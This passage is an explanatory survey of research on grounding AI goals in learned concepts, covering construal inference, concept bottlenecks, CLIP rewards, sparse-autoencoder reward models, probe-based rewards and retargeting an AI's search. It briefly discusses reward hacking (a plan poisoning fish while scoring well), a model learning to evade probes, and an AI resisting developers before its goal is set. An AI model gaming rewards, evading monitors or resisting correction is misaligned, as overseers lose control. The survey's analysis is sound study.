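In the laptop example, the robot lacks a concept that the person has. Sometimes the person lacks a concept that the observer has. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, imagine someone standing in a bike lane without realising what it is. An observer who assumes that this person understands bike lanes might conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

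Rane and colleagues call the simplified picture that a person plans with a "construal". Let $T$ be the true rules for what follows each action, $\tilde{T}$ the person's version of those rules, and $\zeta$ the observed behaviour. Standard IRL infers the reward $R$ on the assumption that the person plans with $T$. Their method infers the reward and the construal together:

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\,P(R, \tilde{T})$$

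In their main example, Alice prefers the coffee at a bakery to the coffee at a fast-food restaurant. Buildings surround the bakery, and she could cut through some of them if she knew they were unlocked. To see what the joint inference adds, suppose an observer watches three walks. On the first, the bakery is in the open and Alice goes there. On the other two, it is enclosed and she goes to the restaurant. Suppose also that, 95% of the time, she ends up where her preferences and beliefs would send her.

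| Alice's preference | Does she know about the unlocked buildings? | Predicted destinations | Probability of the three walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | Bakery, bakery, bakery | 0.002 |
| Bakery | No | Bakery, restaurant, restaurant | 0.857 |
| Restaurant | Yes | Restaurant, restaurant, restaurant | 0.045 |
| Restaurant | No | Restaurant, restaurant, restaurant | 0.045 |

An observer who assumes that Alice knows about the buildings compares only the two "yes" rows and puts the chance that she prefers the bakery at 5%. An observer who starts with all four rows equally likely puts it at 90.5%. Without the first walk, that second figure would be about one in three, because never going to the bakery could mean either that she dislikes it or that she can't see a way in.

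Rane and colleagues simulated such cases in grid mazes where some blocks contained "notches" that a walker could pass through. In the hardest case, the walker did not know about the notches and preferred a goal that was enclosed in two of the three mazes. Standard IRL inferred the wrong preference with high confidence, while the joint method inferred the correct one.

They also use an upper limit, taken from earlier work by Viano and colleagues, on the difference in performance that can result from ignoring construals:

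$$\frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}\,\lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde{T}(\cdot \mid s,a)\rVert_1$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight on future rewards and $|R|^{\max}$ is the largest reward. This is not very informative for a maze. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the walker takes a notch for a wall, the limit is 180 times the largest reward, but no two ways of behaving can differ by more than 20 times that reward. The simulations are therefore better evidence that the problem is real.

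The researchers showed the same walks to 100 people and asked which goal each walker preferred. At least 98% answered correctly in three of the four scenarios, and 70% did in the hardest one. People's answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint method and at 0.757 with standard IRL, but each correlation is based on only four scenarios. The instructions also mentioned that some walkers might not notice the notches. Participants could clearly use this hint, but they might not have thought of it themselves.

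This method models the person's own concepts, including what they leave out, so it addresses part of the pointers problem. An AI can infer what a person wanted without assuming that the person knew as much as it does. For example, if someone had never heard of a financial support scheme, the AI would not treat their failure to apply as a lack of interest. However, Rane and colleagues supplied the possible construals themselves and acknowledge that a hard-coded list would not be enough in the real world. The AI would also have to translate the person's concepts into variables in its own model. Their later paper, *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), argues more generally that people and AI systems need shared concepts before they can share values, and reviews how each learns concepts.

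### Agents that act only through named concepts

Designers can also restrict the agent itself, so that it chooses actions using only concepts they have named. A concept bottleneck is a stage in a model that converts the input into a list of such concepts and passes only that list to later stages. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes such agents for Atari games. An agent first lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. It then computes relations between them, such as distance and speed, and uses these to choose an action. A small neural network learns to make this choice through reinforcement learning, and an algorithm then converts the network into a decision tree that people can read.

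Across nine games, the agents scored roughly as well as ordinary deep networks or better. The readable tree also showed, unexpectedly, that in Pong, a game in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles, the agent mostly ignored the ball and positioned its paddle based on its opponent's. Delfosse and colleagues found that the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a small delay, so the vertical positions of the ball and that paddle have a correlation above 0.99. The ball flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable cue.

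To test this explanation, the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing. Both the bottleneck agents and the deep networks fell to the level of random play. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the deep networks' actions had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the networks' behaviour had looked sensible.

The bottleneck made it easy for the researchers to correct the agent by removing the opponent from the list of objects. The resulting agent could play whether or not the opponent was visible. Removing only the distance between the two paddles might not have been enough for an agent that still used a neural network, because the network could recompute the distance from the paddles' positions. In a separate test, removing all the relations significantly hurt the neural agents in only one game, but hurt the decision trees in six.

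Delfosse and colleagues call the Pong problem goal misalignment. Unlike the CoinRun agent, which remained skilful when it ignored the coin, the Pong agent could no longer play. Its failure therefore looks more like reliance on a bad cue than pursuit of a different goal.

Their Kangaroo example is closer to a wrong goal. According to the game's documentation, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents tend to stay there and punch. The researchers added a reward computed from the named concepts,

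$$R^{\text{exp}} = \sum_{g} \alpha_g\, g$$

where each $g$ is the value of a relation and $\alpha_g$ is a weight. With a reward based on the distance between mother and joey, the agent completed the level. The researchers had to choose the relation and its weight themselves, because the bottleneck provides the terms for stating a goal but not the goal.

The designers of these agents choose the concepts and the agents have to use them, so the concepts affect the agents' behaviour. However, it is difficult to make the list of concepts complete and accurate. The agents received their objects from the game's memory, which is almost perfectly accurate. When the researchers made detection noisier, neural versions of the agents learned comparably well in every game but Kangaroo. The list also omits maze layouts, which a player needs in a game like Ms. Pac-Man. A follow-up, *Interpretable end-to-end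 Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024), replaces the objects from memory with components that learn to find objects in the image without labels. Learning good concepts without strong supervision remains an open problem, and a concept like "this person is well" has no equivalent of game memory to supply accurate values.

### Borrowing a concept from a vision-language model

A model trained on captioned images may already have a usable concept for a goal that someone states in words. CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, has two networks, one for images and one for text. Training makes the vectors for an image and its own caption similar, and those for mismatched pairs different. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this similarity as a reward. If $x$ is CLIP's vector for a picture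 of the current state and $g$ is its vector for the text of the goal, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$R(s) = \frac{g \cdot x}{\lVert g \rVert\,\lVert x \rVert}$$

They trained a simulated humanoid robot this way on eight poses, most of which had no other reward function. A typical goal was "a humanoid robot kneeling".

The picture also contains much that is irrelevant to the pose, such as the floor. To reduce its influence, the researchers tried adding a neutral description $b$, "a humanoid robot". With all the vectors scaled to length 1, and $L$ the line through $b$ and $g$, the adjusted reward is

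$$R_\alpha(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert \alpha\,\text{proj}_L\,x + (1-\alpha)\,x - g \big\rVert^2$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this equals the cosine, because $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - g\rVert^2 = 1 - x \cdot g$ for vectors of length 1. A larger $\alpha$ removes more of what lies off the line from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling". For kneeling, the adjustment brought the reward closer to human labels, mostly for the smaller CLIP models.

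Even without the adjustment, the robot learned five of the eight poses, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position. For each of these, a rater judged all 100 test runs successful, meaning that the robot held the pose for at least half the time. The robot succeeded in 64% of runs for "hands on hips", and in none for "arms crossed" or "standing on one leg". Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that the robot's round feet may make it impossible to stand on one leg in the simulator. They attribute the other two failures to CLIP, which probably cannot distinguish these poses from ordinary standing. If so, the reward was too coarse to capture these concepts. Separate image and text models also disagree on fine distinctions.

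The reward also depended on how the scene looked. In the original simulator, the robot knelt successfully in 36% of runs. Making the colours more realistic raised this to 91%, and moving the camera as well raised it to 100%. The robot learned to kneel only with the largest of four CLIP models. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) also found that larger models gave more accurate rewards and so produced more capable agents. Better models may therefore fix failures like the one with crossed arms.

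Larger models will not fix every problem, however. The concept of kneeling is in CLIP, and the robot's own network only has to find movements that produce high-scoring pictures. If someone used the same method on the lake with the goal "healthy fish", the reward would measure how well a photograph matched those words. The plan that poisoned the fish but gave better photographs would probably still score higher, however well CLIP represented the phrase. Rocamonde and colleagues recommend independent monitoring of agents trained this way, and leave it to later work to test how robust such rewards are to optimisation pressure. A later method, *FuRL* (2024), treats rewards from vision-language models as "fuzzy" and aims to address the difficulties of using them directly.

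### A reward model built on sparse autoencoder features

CLIP outputs a single score with no explanation. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces SARM, a reward model for text whose score is a sum over features that people can inspect.

They first train a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama-3 language model, using only the activations at the end of each sentence so that the features reflect more than a single word. They then discard the model's later layers and connect the autoencoder's features directly to the reward:

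$$r = \sum_i w_i\, z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on the last token of the answer. The weights $w_i$ come from the usual training on pairs of answers, so nobody has to rate answers separately for qualities such as honesty or politeness. After training, GPT-4o labels each feature based on the texts that activate it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the models on RewardBench 2, which compares reward models' choices with the correct ones. The 4.3-billion-parameter version of SARM scored 73.6, compared with 72.5 for the best other model listed, which has 27 billion parameters. The two smaller versions of SARM scored 62.5 and 64.2, below every other model on the list, the closest being GPT-4o at 64.9. Restricting the reward to a sum of sparse features therefore need not reduce accuracy, at least in the largest version.

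It is less clear how much the accuracy depends on the features' meanings. When the researchers replaced the trained autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4. The autoencoder's features clearly helped, but the model achieved most of its performance without them.

Because the reward is a simple sum, people can change what it favours by changing a weight. To test this, Zhang and colleagues picked the feature most closely associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. The scores of good answers to safety questions rose, while the distribution of scores for all other answers barely moved. But that distribution combined bad answers to safety questions with answers on all other subjects, so the scores of the bad safety answers could also have risen without visibly changing it, which would have undone some of the benefit. The test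 also only rescored existing answers, and training a language model on the edited reward would be a stricter test.

The labels may also be inaccurate. GPT-4o labelled one feature with a positive weight as being about communication, privacy and ethical considerations, but one of the texts that activated it was a standard closing line inviting the user to ask further questions. Another feature, labelled derogatory and offensive, was active on advice to live frugally and use aliases. If the first feature responds partly to polite endings, raising its weight to make a system more ethical could also make the system end more answers politely.

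Zhang and colleagues kept the autoencoder's weights fixed while training the reward model, but trained the layers below it. Those layers could learn to activate a feature on new kinds of text if doing so improved the score, so a feature's meaning can change even when the autoencoder does not. Labelling the features after training helps, but the labels would need checking again after any further training. The concepts also belong to the reward model, and the language model trained against it may represent ethics quite differently, or may represent only the kinds of answer that score well.

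### When the data fit several concepts

All of these methods can end up with two concepts that fit the training data equally well. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues argue in *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) that this happens to almost every concept outside mathematics, because a concept usually refers to a collection of features that tend to occur together. For example, doctors once defined death by the heart stopping, which nearly always went with permanent unconsciousness and brain decay. Surgeons later learned to stop and restart a heart, so a police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for causing deaths.

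Franklin and colleagues call this "model splintering", and the remedy "concept extrapolation", which means extending a concept to new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. In their machine learning example, a classifier trained on wolves in snow and foxes on grass may learn to tell white from green, and then fail when the animals appear elsewhere. A real classifier for collapsed lungs detected chest drains, which are part of the treatment, so it was useless for finding untreated patients.

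One way to extrapolate is to keep several hypotheses and look for cases where they disagree. *CoinRun* tests this with an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent then explored 50 new levels where the coin was elsewhere and received no reward. An algorithm called ACE used images from these levels and the original rewards to produce two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. A person could then look at one high-scoring image for each function and choose the coin, which takes a single bit of information.

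After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with about 59% for the ordinary agent. A version that maximised the average of both candidates, without a human choosing between them, got it in 65.42%. The ACE agent also turned back for coins it had passed, which the ordinary agent did not. This is good evidence that the agent's goal had changed, though it comes from one simple game. ACE is proprietary, so other researchers cannot easily check how it found the right two candidates. *CoinRun* describes a similar published method that trains one network with several outputs, all of which have to fit the labelled data, and penalises them for giving related answers on new, unlabelled data.

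In this approach, the learner proposes concepts and a person chooses between them. That suits CoinRun, where the designers knew what they wanted and could recognise it in a picture. People had not settled what they meant by "death" before surgeons could restart hearts, so an AI could have pointed out the ambiguity but could not have resolved it from old medical records. The method also requires that the person can tell the candidate concepts apart using images or other evidence. For the diamond in the vault, the candidates would be "the diamond is there" and "the camera shows the diamond", and the best image for each could be identical.

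## Using a reading of internal activations as the reward

CLIP scores a robot's pose against a phrase, and SARM adds up the features of a reward model, so in both cases the concept comes from a network other than the one being trained. A developer can also read the concept from a copy of the model being trained. If a probe can tell true claims from invented ones, reinforcement learning can favour outputs whose claims the probe rates as true. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried this on hallucinations, or invented facts, in *Features as Rewards*.

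### Scoring corrections with a frozen copy

They used Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, and gave it questions that call for long answers full of checkable details. Each answer contained about 63 claims on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model that could search the web, judged about 17.5 of them false.

The training has four steps:

1. One probe marks where each claim in an answer begins and ends.
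2. A second probe estimates the probability that each claim is false, and flags the claim if this is at least 0.7.
3. For each flagged claim, the model decides whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a short passage that does so.
4. Two further probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, estimate the probability that the passage succeeded. This becomes the reward.

In one answer, the model claimed that the European Commission had blocked a deal between Siemens and Alstom in 2005. It then retracted the claim, writing that it was not aware of such a deal in 2005. A correction would have given the right year, 2019.

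Gemini supplied the labels for all four probes. It checked nearly five million claims from the original Gemma's answers and graded about 660,000 of Gemma's attempts to correct or retract the false claims. Only 14.7% of the corrections succeeded, compared with 69.4% of the retractions.

Because retracting is so much easier, the reward has to favour corrections. If $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the two probes' probabilities of success, the rewards are

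$$R_{\text{correct}} = \text{clip}(p_c,\ 0.1,\ 0.95) \qquad R_{\text{retract}} = 0.65 \times \text{clip}(p_r - \lambda,\ 0.1,\ 0.95)$$

where "clip" keeps a number between the two limits. The penalty $\lambda$ starts at 0 and changes after each step by $0.2\,(\rho - 0.4)$, where $\rho$ is the current share of retractions, so retracting pays less whenever the model does it more than 40% of the time. The original Gemma also checks each passage in words. Illegible text gets −0.2, a vague passage gets 0, and a correction that is not specific enough gets at most 0.65.

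Early training shows why the penalty was needed. By step 60, the model correctly retracted about half of the errors the probes had caught but fixed less than 3% of them. By step 360, it correctly retracted 36% and fixed about 17%.

The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the passage, not those of the model in training. That model can therefore raise its reward only by writing different text. This design is meant to prevent it from learning to evade the probes by changing its activations, a central concern in the dispute over training on internals.

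### Where the 58% comes from

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. For each flagged claim, it samples 32 passages and finds the most common action among them. It keeps the passage the probe scores highest among those with that action and inserts it into the answer. The model then continues writing from there. The results for the stages below are averages over three training runs.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Reduction |
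|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model, passages inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After subtracting the errors that the passages resolve | 7.4 | 13 points |

Someone who used the trained model without the probes would get only the first 10 points. Those points are the most interesting for grounding a goal because they show that the model became slightly more careful in its original answers, even though training rewarded only the corrections and retractions. Prasad and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma directly on the data used to fit the reward probes. In their single run, this reduced hallucinations by 39.4% overall but not at all in the original answers.

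Much of the 35 points can be achieved without training. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a web article about the same experiment, reports a 24.9% reduction from inserting passages into the original Gemma's answers. An early correction may stop the model from building on a mistake or make it more cautious afterwards. The trained model also made slightly fewer claims when passages were inserted, about 59 per answer.

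With the probes and the inserted passages, the original Gemma achieved a total reduction of about 31%. The published figures imply a reduction of about 57% for the trained model with one passage per flag, so training added about 26 percentage points to what the monitoring system achieved alone. Drawing 32 passages instead of one added about one more point.

The last 13 points are a net figure, because the probes make mistakes. The probe that classifies claims had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out data. In use, when it read the trained model's activations and relied on another probe to find the claims, about 85% of its flags were correct and it caught 56% of the false claims. These figures were 88% and 61% when nothing was inserted into the answers. Of the false claims the probe caught, the model fixed 22%, correctly retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%.

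That resolves about 3.1 false claims per answer, but the system also wrongly changes or retracts about 0.9 true ones. When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the original Gemma maintained it roughly 30 to 45% of the time. The trained model almost never did, probably because the reward gives positive scores only for correcting and retracting. It has learned to back down whenever it is challenged, which works well if most challenges are justified but is different from learning the goal of making true claims.

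In about 3% of answers, a bad retraction disrupted the rest of the text. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the model corrected one detail, later wrote that it knew of no such case, and then kept retracting its own statements.

### What the probes replace

Scoring the first 300 steps with the probes cost about $3,818 (12.43 hours on 128 processors at $2.40 an hour each). Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost $344,064 (32,768 passages per step at $35 per thousand web searches).

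This comparison leaves out the cost of labelling the probes' training data. Gemini checked each claim twice, in batches of ten, and graded the corrections and retractions separately. At the same price, and assuming one search per request, this labelling would cost roughly $58,000. Including it would reduce the saving for a single run from ninetyfold to between five- and sixfold, although later runs could reuse the probes.

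Gemma can instead grade its own passages from 1 to 10, which takes fewer resources. Prasad and colleagues sampled 256 passages from the original Gemma for each flagged claim. Selecting passages with the probes resolved about 34% of the errors, compared with about 22% when selecting by Gemma's grades and 17% with a single passage and no selection. In an earlier version of the experiment, training on Gemma's own grades increased hallucinations.

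The researchers conclude that Gemma's activations give a better ranking of the passages than Gemma can give in words. But the probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of Gemini's grades, and Gemma was shown none when it graded the passages. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of reading activations from the benefit of having labels.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to separate these effects. Its models judged whether an answer met each criterion in a rubric, a list of weighted requirements for a particular question. Their verdicts were scored against GPT-4o's, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. On science questions, the written verdicts of the small model Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.443 before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it on GPT-4o's verdicts raised this to 0.708, and a linear probe on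 the original, frozen model reached 0.835. On a second dataset with a more uniform format, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the probe, at 0.902 against 0.875. So labels account for a large part of a probe's advantage, and reading the activations sometimes adds more.

### The same grader at both ends

Gemini labelled the data for the probes and also scored the final result, using the same prompts and tools. If Gemini tended to reject true claims that few web pages mention, the probes would learn to do the same, the model would learn to retract those claims, and Gemini would count the retractions as successes. This is the human simulator problem from the diamond example, with Gemini in place of the person watching the video. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 labels by hand but did not report an error rate.

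Some of the published examples also suggest that Gemini's grading was lenient. In one, the model replaced a citation of an apparently nonexistent 2010 study with a general remark that numerous studies support the link, and Gemini graded this as a successful correction. The new text is true, but it gives the reader less information than a real citation would.

Other checks found little damage to the model. In a blind comparison of 999 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Scores on ten standard tests, most of which don't use Gemini as a judge, stayed close to the original model's, though the score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

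All of the researchers work at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability work, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence than more tests by the same team. Goodfire argues that success on hallucinations gives reason to expect success on other tasks that are hard to check, but facts are an unusually favourable case because a grader can look them up. The probes are trained to reproduce Gemini's judgement with less computation, and nothing in their training corrects Gemini's mistakes. Well-being has no comparable grader and no equivalent of the Atari agents' game memory.

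The concept in this experiment is also narrower than truth. The reward measures whether Gemini would accept a correction or retraction of a claim that a probe has already flagged.

### Accurate probes can give poor rewards

Xie and colleagues also used their probes to train a model. For each science question, Qwen3-4B-Base wrote four answers. A probe on a frozen judge model estimated the probability $p_j$ that an answer met criterion $j$, and the reward was the average of these probabilities, weighted by the importance $|w_j|$ of each criterion:

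$$R = \frac{\sum_j |w_j|\, p_j}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

When a probe on Qwen3-1.7B supplied the reward, the trained model's score on 100 held-out questions rose from 0.232 to 0.643. When an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts supplied it, the score rose to 0.594, and the judging took 10.7 times as long. The probe may not have produced a better model, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.573 to 0.708 for the probe and 0.523 to 0.662 for the judge). The probe's labels cost about $2.43.

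GPT-4o supplied both the labels and the final scores, so this experiment has the same weakness as Goodfire's, but Xie and colleagues report two checks that don't rely on GPT-4o. In a blind test, members of the research team preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's in 72 of 100 pairs. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions with fixed answers, rose from 33.5% to 38.8%.

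The probes that agreed best with GPT-4o on a fixed set of answers did not produce the best trained models:

| Size of the probed model | Agreement with GPT-4o | Score of the model trained with this kind of probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |

The training algorithm may explain this. It compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, $A_i = R_i - \bar{R}$, and makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely. If four answers get rewards of 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99, every $A_i$ is close to zero, even if the answers differ a lot in quality. Some versions of the algorithm also divide by the spread of the rewards, which can turn small random differences into strong signals. Xie and colleagues examined a small sample of eight groups of answers for each judge, and the 8-billion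 probe's rewards were nearly constant within every group. They offer this only as a possible explanation.

Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, found the same problem in a different setting. They trained a model to write practice tasks for a second model, the solver. A task is useful if the solver succeeds in one, two or three of eight attempts, because the solver can then learn from it. A single attempt at a realistic software task can take tens of minutes, so they fitted a probe to a frozen copy of the task writer to predict whether a task would be useful. They used the probe's output as the reward.

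They report that a probe can classify held-out examples well and still be almost useless as a reward, because it gives nearly the same score to every task the model writes. Before training, they therefore measured the variance of each probe's rewards on tasks from the untrained model. Across 12 probes, this variance correlated at 0.735 with how much the reward rose in a short training run. Most of that correlation came from the difference between mathematics and coding. With only six probes in each domain, the correlation was 0.95 within mathematics and −0.20 within coding. The measure can help rule out a nearly constant probe, but it is a poor guide for choosing among the rest.

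Conversely, fairly inaccurate probes gave useful rewards. Wolf and colleagues' chosen probes had a balanced accuracy of only 0.59 to 0.66, where guessing scores 0.5. With these probes as the reward, the share of useful coding tasks rose from 10.1% to 20.0% for one solver and from 5.3% to 12.6% for a larger one. Using the first solver's actual results as the reward reached only 14.0% and took more than twice as many attempts, possibly because the probe gives every valid task a graded score, while the true label is only yes or no.

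These results don't depend on a grader's opinion, because Wolf and colleagues measured the final tasks by running the solver. In one experiment, the model had to insert bugs into software projects that it had not seen in training. The share of bugs in the useful range rose from 9.8% to 19.6%, but the share that the solver never fixed rose from 18.0% to 60.8%. The model had mostly learned to write harder bugs, and it often made them too hard. The 9.8% figure is based on only 6 of 61 bugs.

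The coding tasks also became less varied. For the smaller solver, the share of tasks on the most common topic rose from 32% to 74%, and sorting was the main theme. Using the lower of two probes' scores as the reward reduced that share only to 69%, and the share of useful tasks fell to 17.3%. Connor Watts of Goodfire is an author of both this paper and the hallucination paper, so this paper is not a fully independent test of the method.

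### How an ordinary reward model resembles a probe

A typical reward model is a language model with a linear final layer. Its score is the same weighted sum that a linear probe uses, computed from the activations $h(y)$ at the end of an answer $y$:

$$r(y) = w \cdot h(y) + b$$

Training fits these scores to people's comparisons, with the probability of preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ given by

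$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big) = \sigma\big(w \cdot [h(y_1) - h(y_2)]\big)$$

The offset $b$ cancels, leaving a linear probe that uses the difference between two sets of activations to predict whether people preferred the first answer. Ordinary training from human preferences therefore already uses a reading of internal activations as its reward.

Training usually changes the whole reward model, including the layers that compute $h$. If people tend to prefer long answers, those layers can learn to represent length more prominently. If the model is frozen, training changes only the probe that reads its activations. Prasad and colleagues argue that this leaves fewer ways to fit limited data wrongly and requires fewer labels. In the rubric experiments, a probe scored 0.805 when trained on 100 questions and 0.834 when trained on 1,000, which supports the claim about labels.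 But a probe fitted to human preferences could still use the wrong concept, such as length, which a pretrained model probably represents already.

The labels also differ. People can prefer an answer for many reasons at once, such as its accuracy, tone or length, and a preference score combines them all. The probe's label, "this correction is accurate", is a single claim that someone can check. If the probe goes wrong, a researcher can at least collect cases where it gave an inaccurate correction a high score.

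In practice, the boundary between the two is less sharp. SARM bases its reward on features that people can inspect, but training changes the layers below them. Goodfire's probes read a frozen model, but they are much larger than a linear probe. The one for corrections has 32 attention heads and was trained on about 489,000 examples, and the one that locates claims is a small four-layer transformer. Probes of this size may compute some of the concept themselves. Prasad and colleagues reported comparisons with self-grading and fine-tuning, but not with an ordinary reward model trained on the same Gemini grades, which would show how much freezing the network matters.

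### Rewards from a model's own confidence

A model's confidence is another internal quantity that can serve as a reward, and it needs no labels. A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, so a developer could reward an answer of $T$ tokens to a question $x$ by its average log-probability:

$$R(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Another version rewards the answer that the model gives most often when it tries the same question several times.

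Suppose that on every question a model gives its top answer 60% of the time and one alternative 40% of the time. If the top answer is right on 70% of questions and the alternative on the other 30%, its accuracy is $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.54$. A reward for confidence would train it to always give its top answer, raising its accuracy to 0.70 without any labels. But on the other 30% of questions, where it used to be right 40% of the time, it would now always be wrong. More training on the same reward would not help, because the reward doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

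A reward tied to a named concept can penalise a confident mistake if the mistake leaves a trace in the activations and the labels are good enough for a probe to find it. Prasad and colleagues trained their probes on claims that Gemini had checked on the web, so the reward depends on information from outside the model. They describe the probes' outputs as the model's "belief" about a concept, which obscures this difference between the two kinds of reward.

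Developers can also measure a model's confidence about a named concept. Xie and colleagues asked their judge models whether an answer met a criterion, and compared the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. This method names the concept in words but uses no labelled examples. On the science rubrics, it scored 0.449 with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, against 0.835 for the probe, and 0.756 with the 8-billion-parameter model, against 0.864 for the probe. The gap may keep shrinking in larger models, and developers could then ask the model without training a probe on labelled examples, though they would still need labels to find out when its "Yes" was wrong.

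## Choosing a goal from what a system has already learned

A system trained on a reward computed from a probe can still end up pursuing something that was only correlated with that reward during training, as the CoinRun agent did. In another family of proposals, developers first let a system learn about the world by whatever method works best, then look among its concepts for a suitable goal and edit the system to pursue it.

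### Retargeting the search

Wentworth set out the simplest version in 2022, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget the Search*. He assumes natural abstraction, in the sense that the AI will have an internal concept for something people would want it to pursue. He also assumes that training gives the AI a general-purpose search process, which takes a goal and works out how to reach it. His follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search*, compares this process to a path-finding algorithm, which accepts any start and end point on its map.

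If $M$ is the AI's world model, $z$ the outcome of a plan $p$, and $g$ the goal, an ideal search returns

$$S(M, g) = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_M\left[\,g(z) \mid p\,\right]$$

Retargeting keeps $S$ and $M$ and replaces $g$, in three steps:

1. Identify the AI's internal concept for the target, such as "what the user intends".
2. Identify the search process.
3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that it takes this concept as its goal.

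Hibbard's model-based utility has much the same form, but here developers pick $g$ after the model exists, so they can inspect the model's variables before choosing among them.

If the CoinRun agent had contained a general path-finder with the end wall as its destination, and a separate concept of the coin, developers could have made the coin the destination without changing any training levels. The inner alignment problem is the gap between what training rewards and what a system learns to pursue. Wentworth claims that retargeting removes this problem completely, because developers set the goal directly instead of relying on the reward to teach it. Developers still have to choose a good target, which is the outer alignment problem.

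Wentworth wants to change the goal only in the outermost call to the search procedure, so that the search can still set its own subgoals. For example, a path-finder planning a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle may first look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, using the same procedure for both. If someone fixed the destination of every call at Seattle, the planner could no longer break the trip into stages.

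He also lists several weaknesses. No single concept may match the target, in which case developers would have to compose it from the AI's concepts. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express this way than "human values". Developers would probably have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it was only partly formed, because the AI might otherwise become dangerous before they retargeted it. He also doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. *alignment targets and the natural abstraction hypothesis* adds that a target is easier to specify the closer the AI's concepts are to people's.

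Wentworth argues that if either assumption fails, many other alignment plans will also be in trouble, and the AI may not be very dangerous. The claim about danger is a guess, since nobody has shown that dangerous capabilities require this kind of search.

### Giving a concept a high value

A comment under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* points out that developers can build a search process into a system instead of waiting for one to emerge. They already do this in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent plans with an explicit world model. Developers who build in the search would know where the system's values are stored. In 2023, Steven Byrnes described a plan of this kind for "brain-like" AI, meaning systems that learn in roughly the way he thinks people do.

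In his account, one part of such a system produces thoughts, including plans, and another gives each thought a positive or negative value. As a simple model, the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of the concepts in it:

$$V(\text{thought}) = \sum_i w_i\, v_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

In Byrnes's example, a person hears someone they admire enormously call the moon wonderful, and becomes a moon enthusiast. If "moon" has a value of 0 and "poster" a value of 2, averaged with equal weight, the idea of hanging up a moon poster is worth 1. Raising "moon" to 10 makes the same idea worth 6. It also changes the value of plans nobody mentioned, such as training to be an astronaut, because they contain the same concept.

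In Byrnes's proposal, an AI first learns about the world, partly from human language. Developers then find the activations that correspond to the phrase "human flourishing", for instance by seeing what becomes active when a character in a video uses the phrase. They give that concept a very high value and perhaps set the value of everything else to zero.

One possible failure Byrnes considers is that the AI might deceive itself into believing that people are flourishing. Like Hibbard, he expects the AI to judge any such plan by its current values and reject it. Another possible failure is that the activations might represent "someone saying the words 'human flourishing'" instead. Byrnes would check for this by studying when they are active and what they connect to, which requires the harder tests that current methods for finding concepts have not passed.

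An AI with a single value might also be incompetent. It would have no reason to charge its battery unless it worked out each time how that helped people flourish. Byrnes suggests letting useful steps acquire some value of their own, as he thinks they do in the brain, but he can't guarantee that the AI won't come to prefer those steps to human flourishing. The timing is also delicate, since developers must set the goal after the AI understands the concept but before it is able and willing to resist them.

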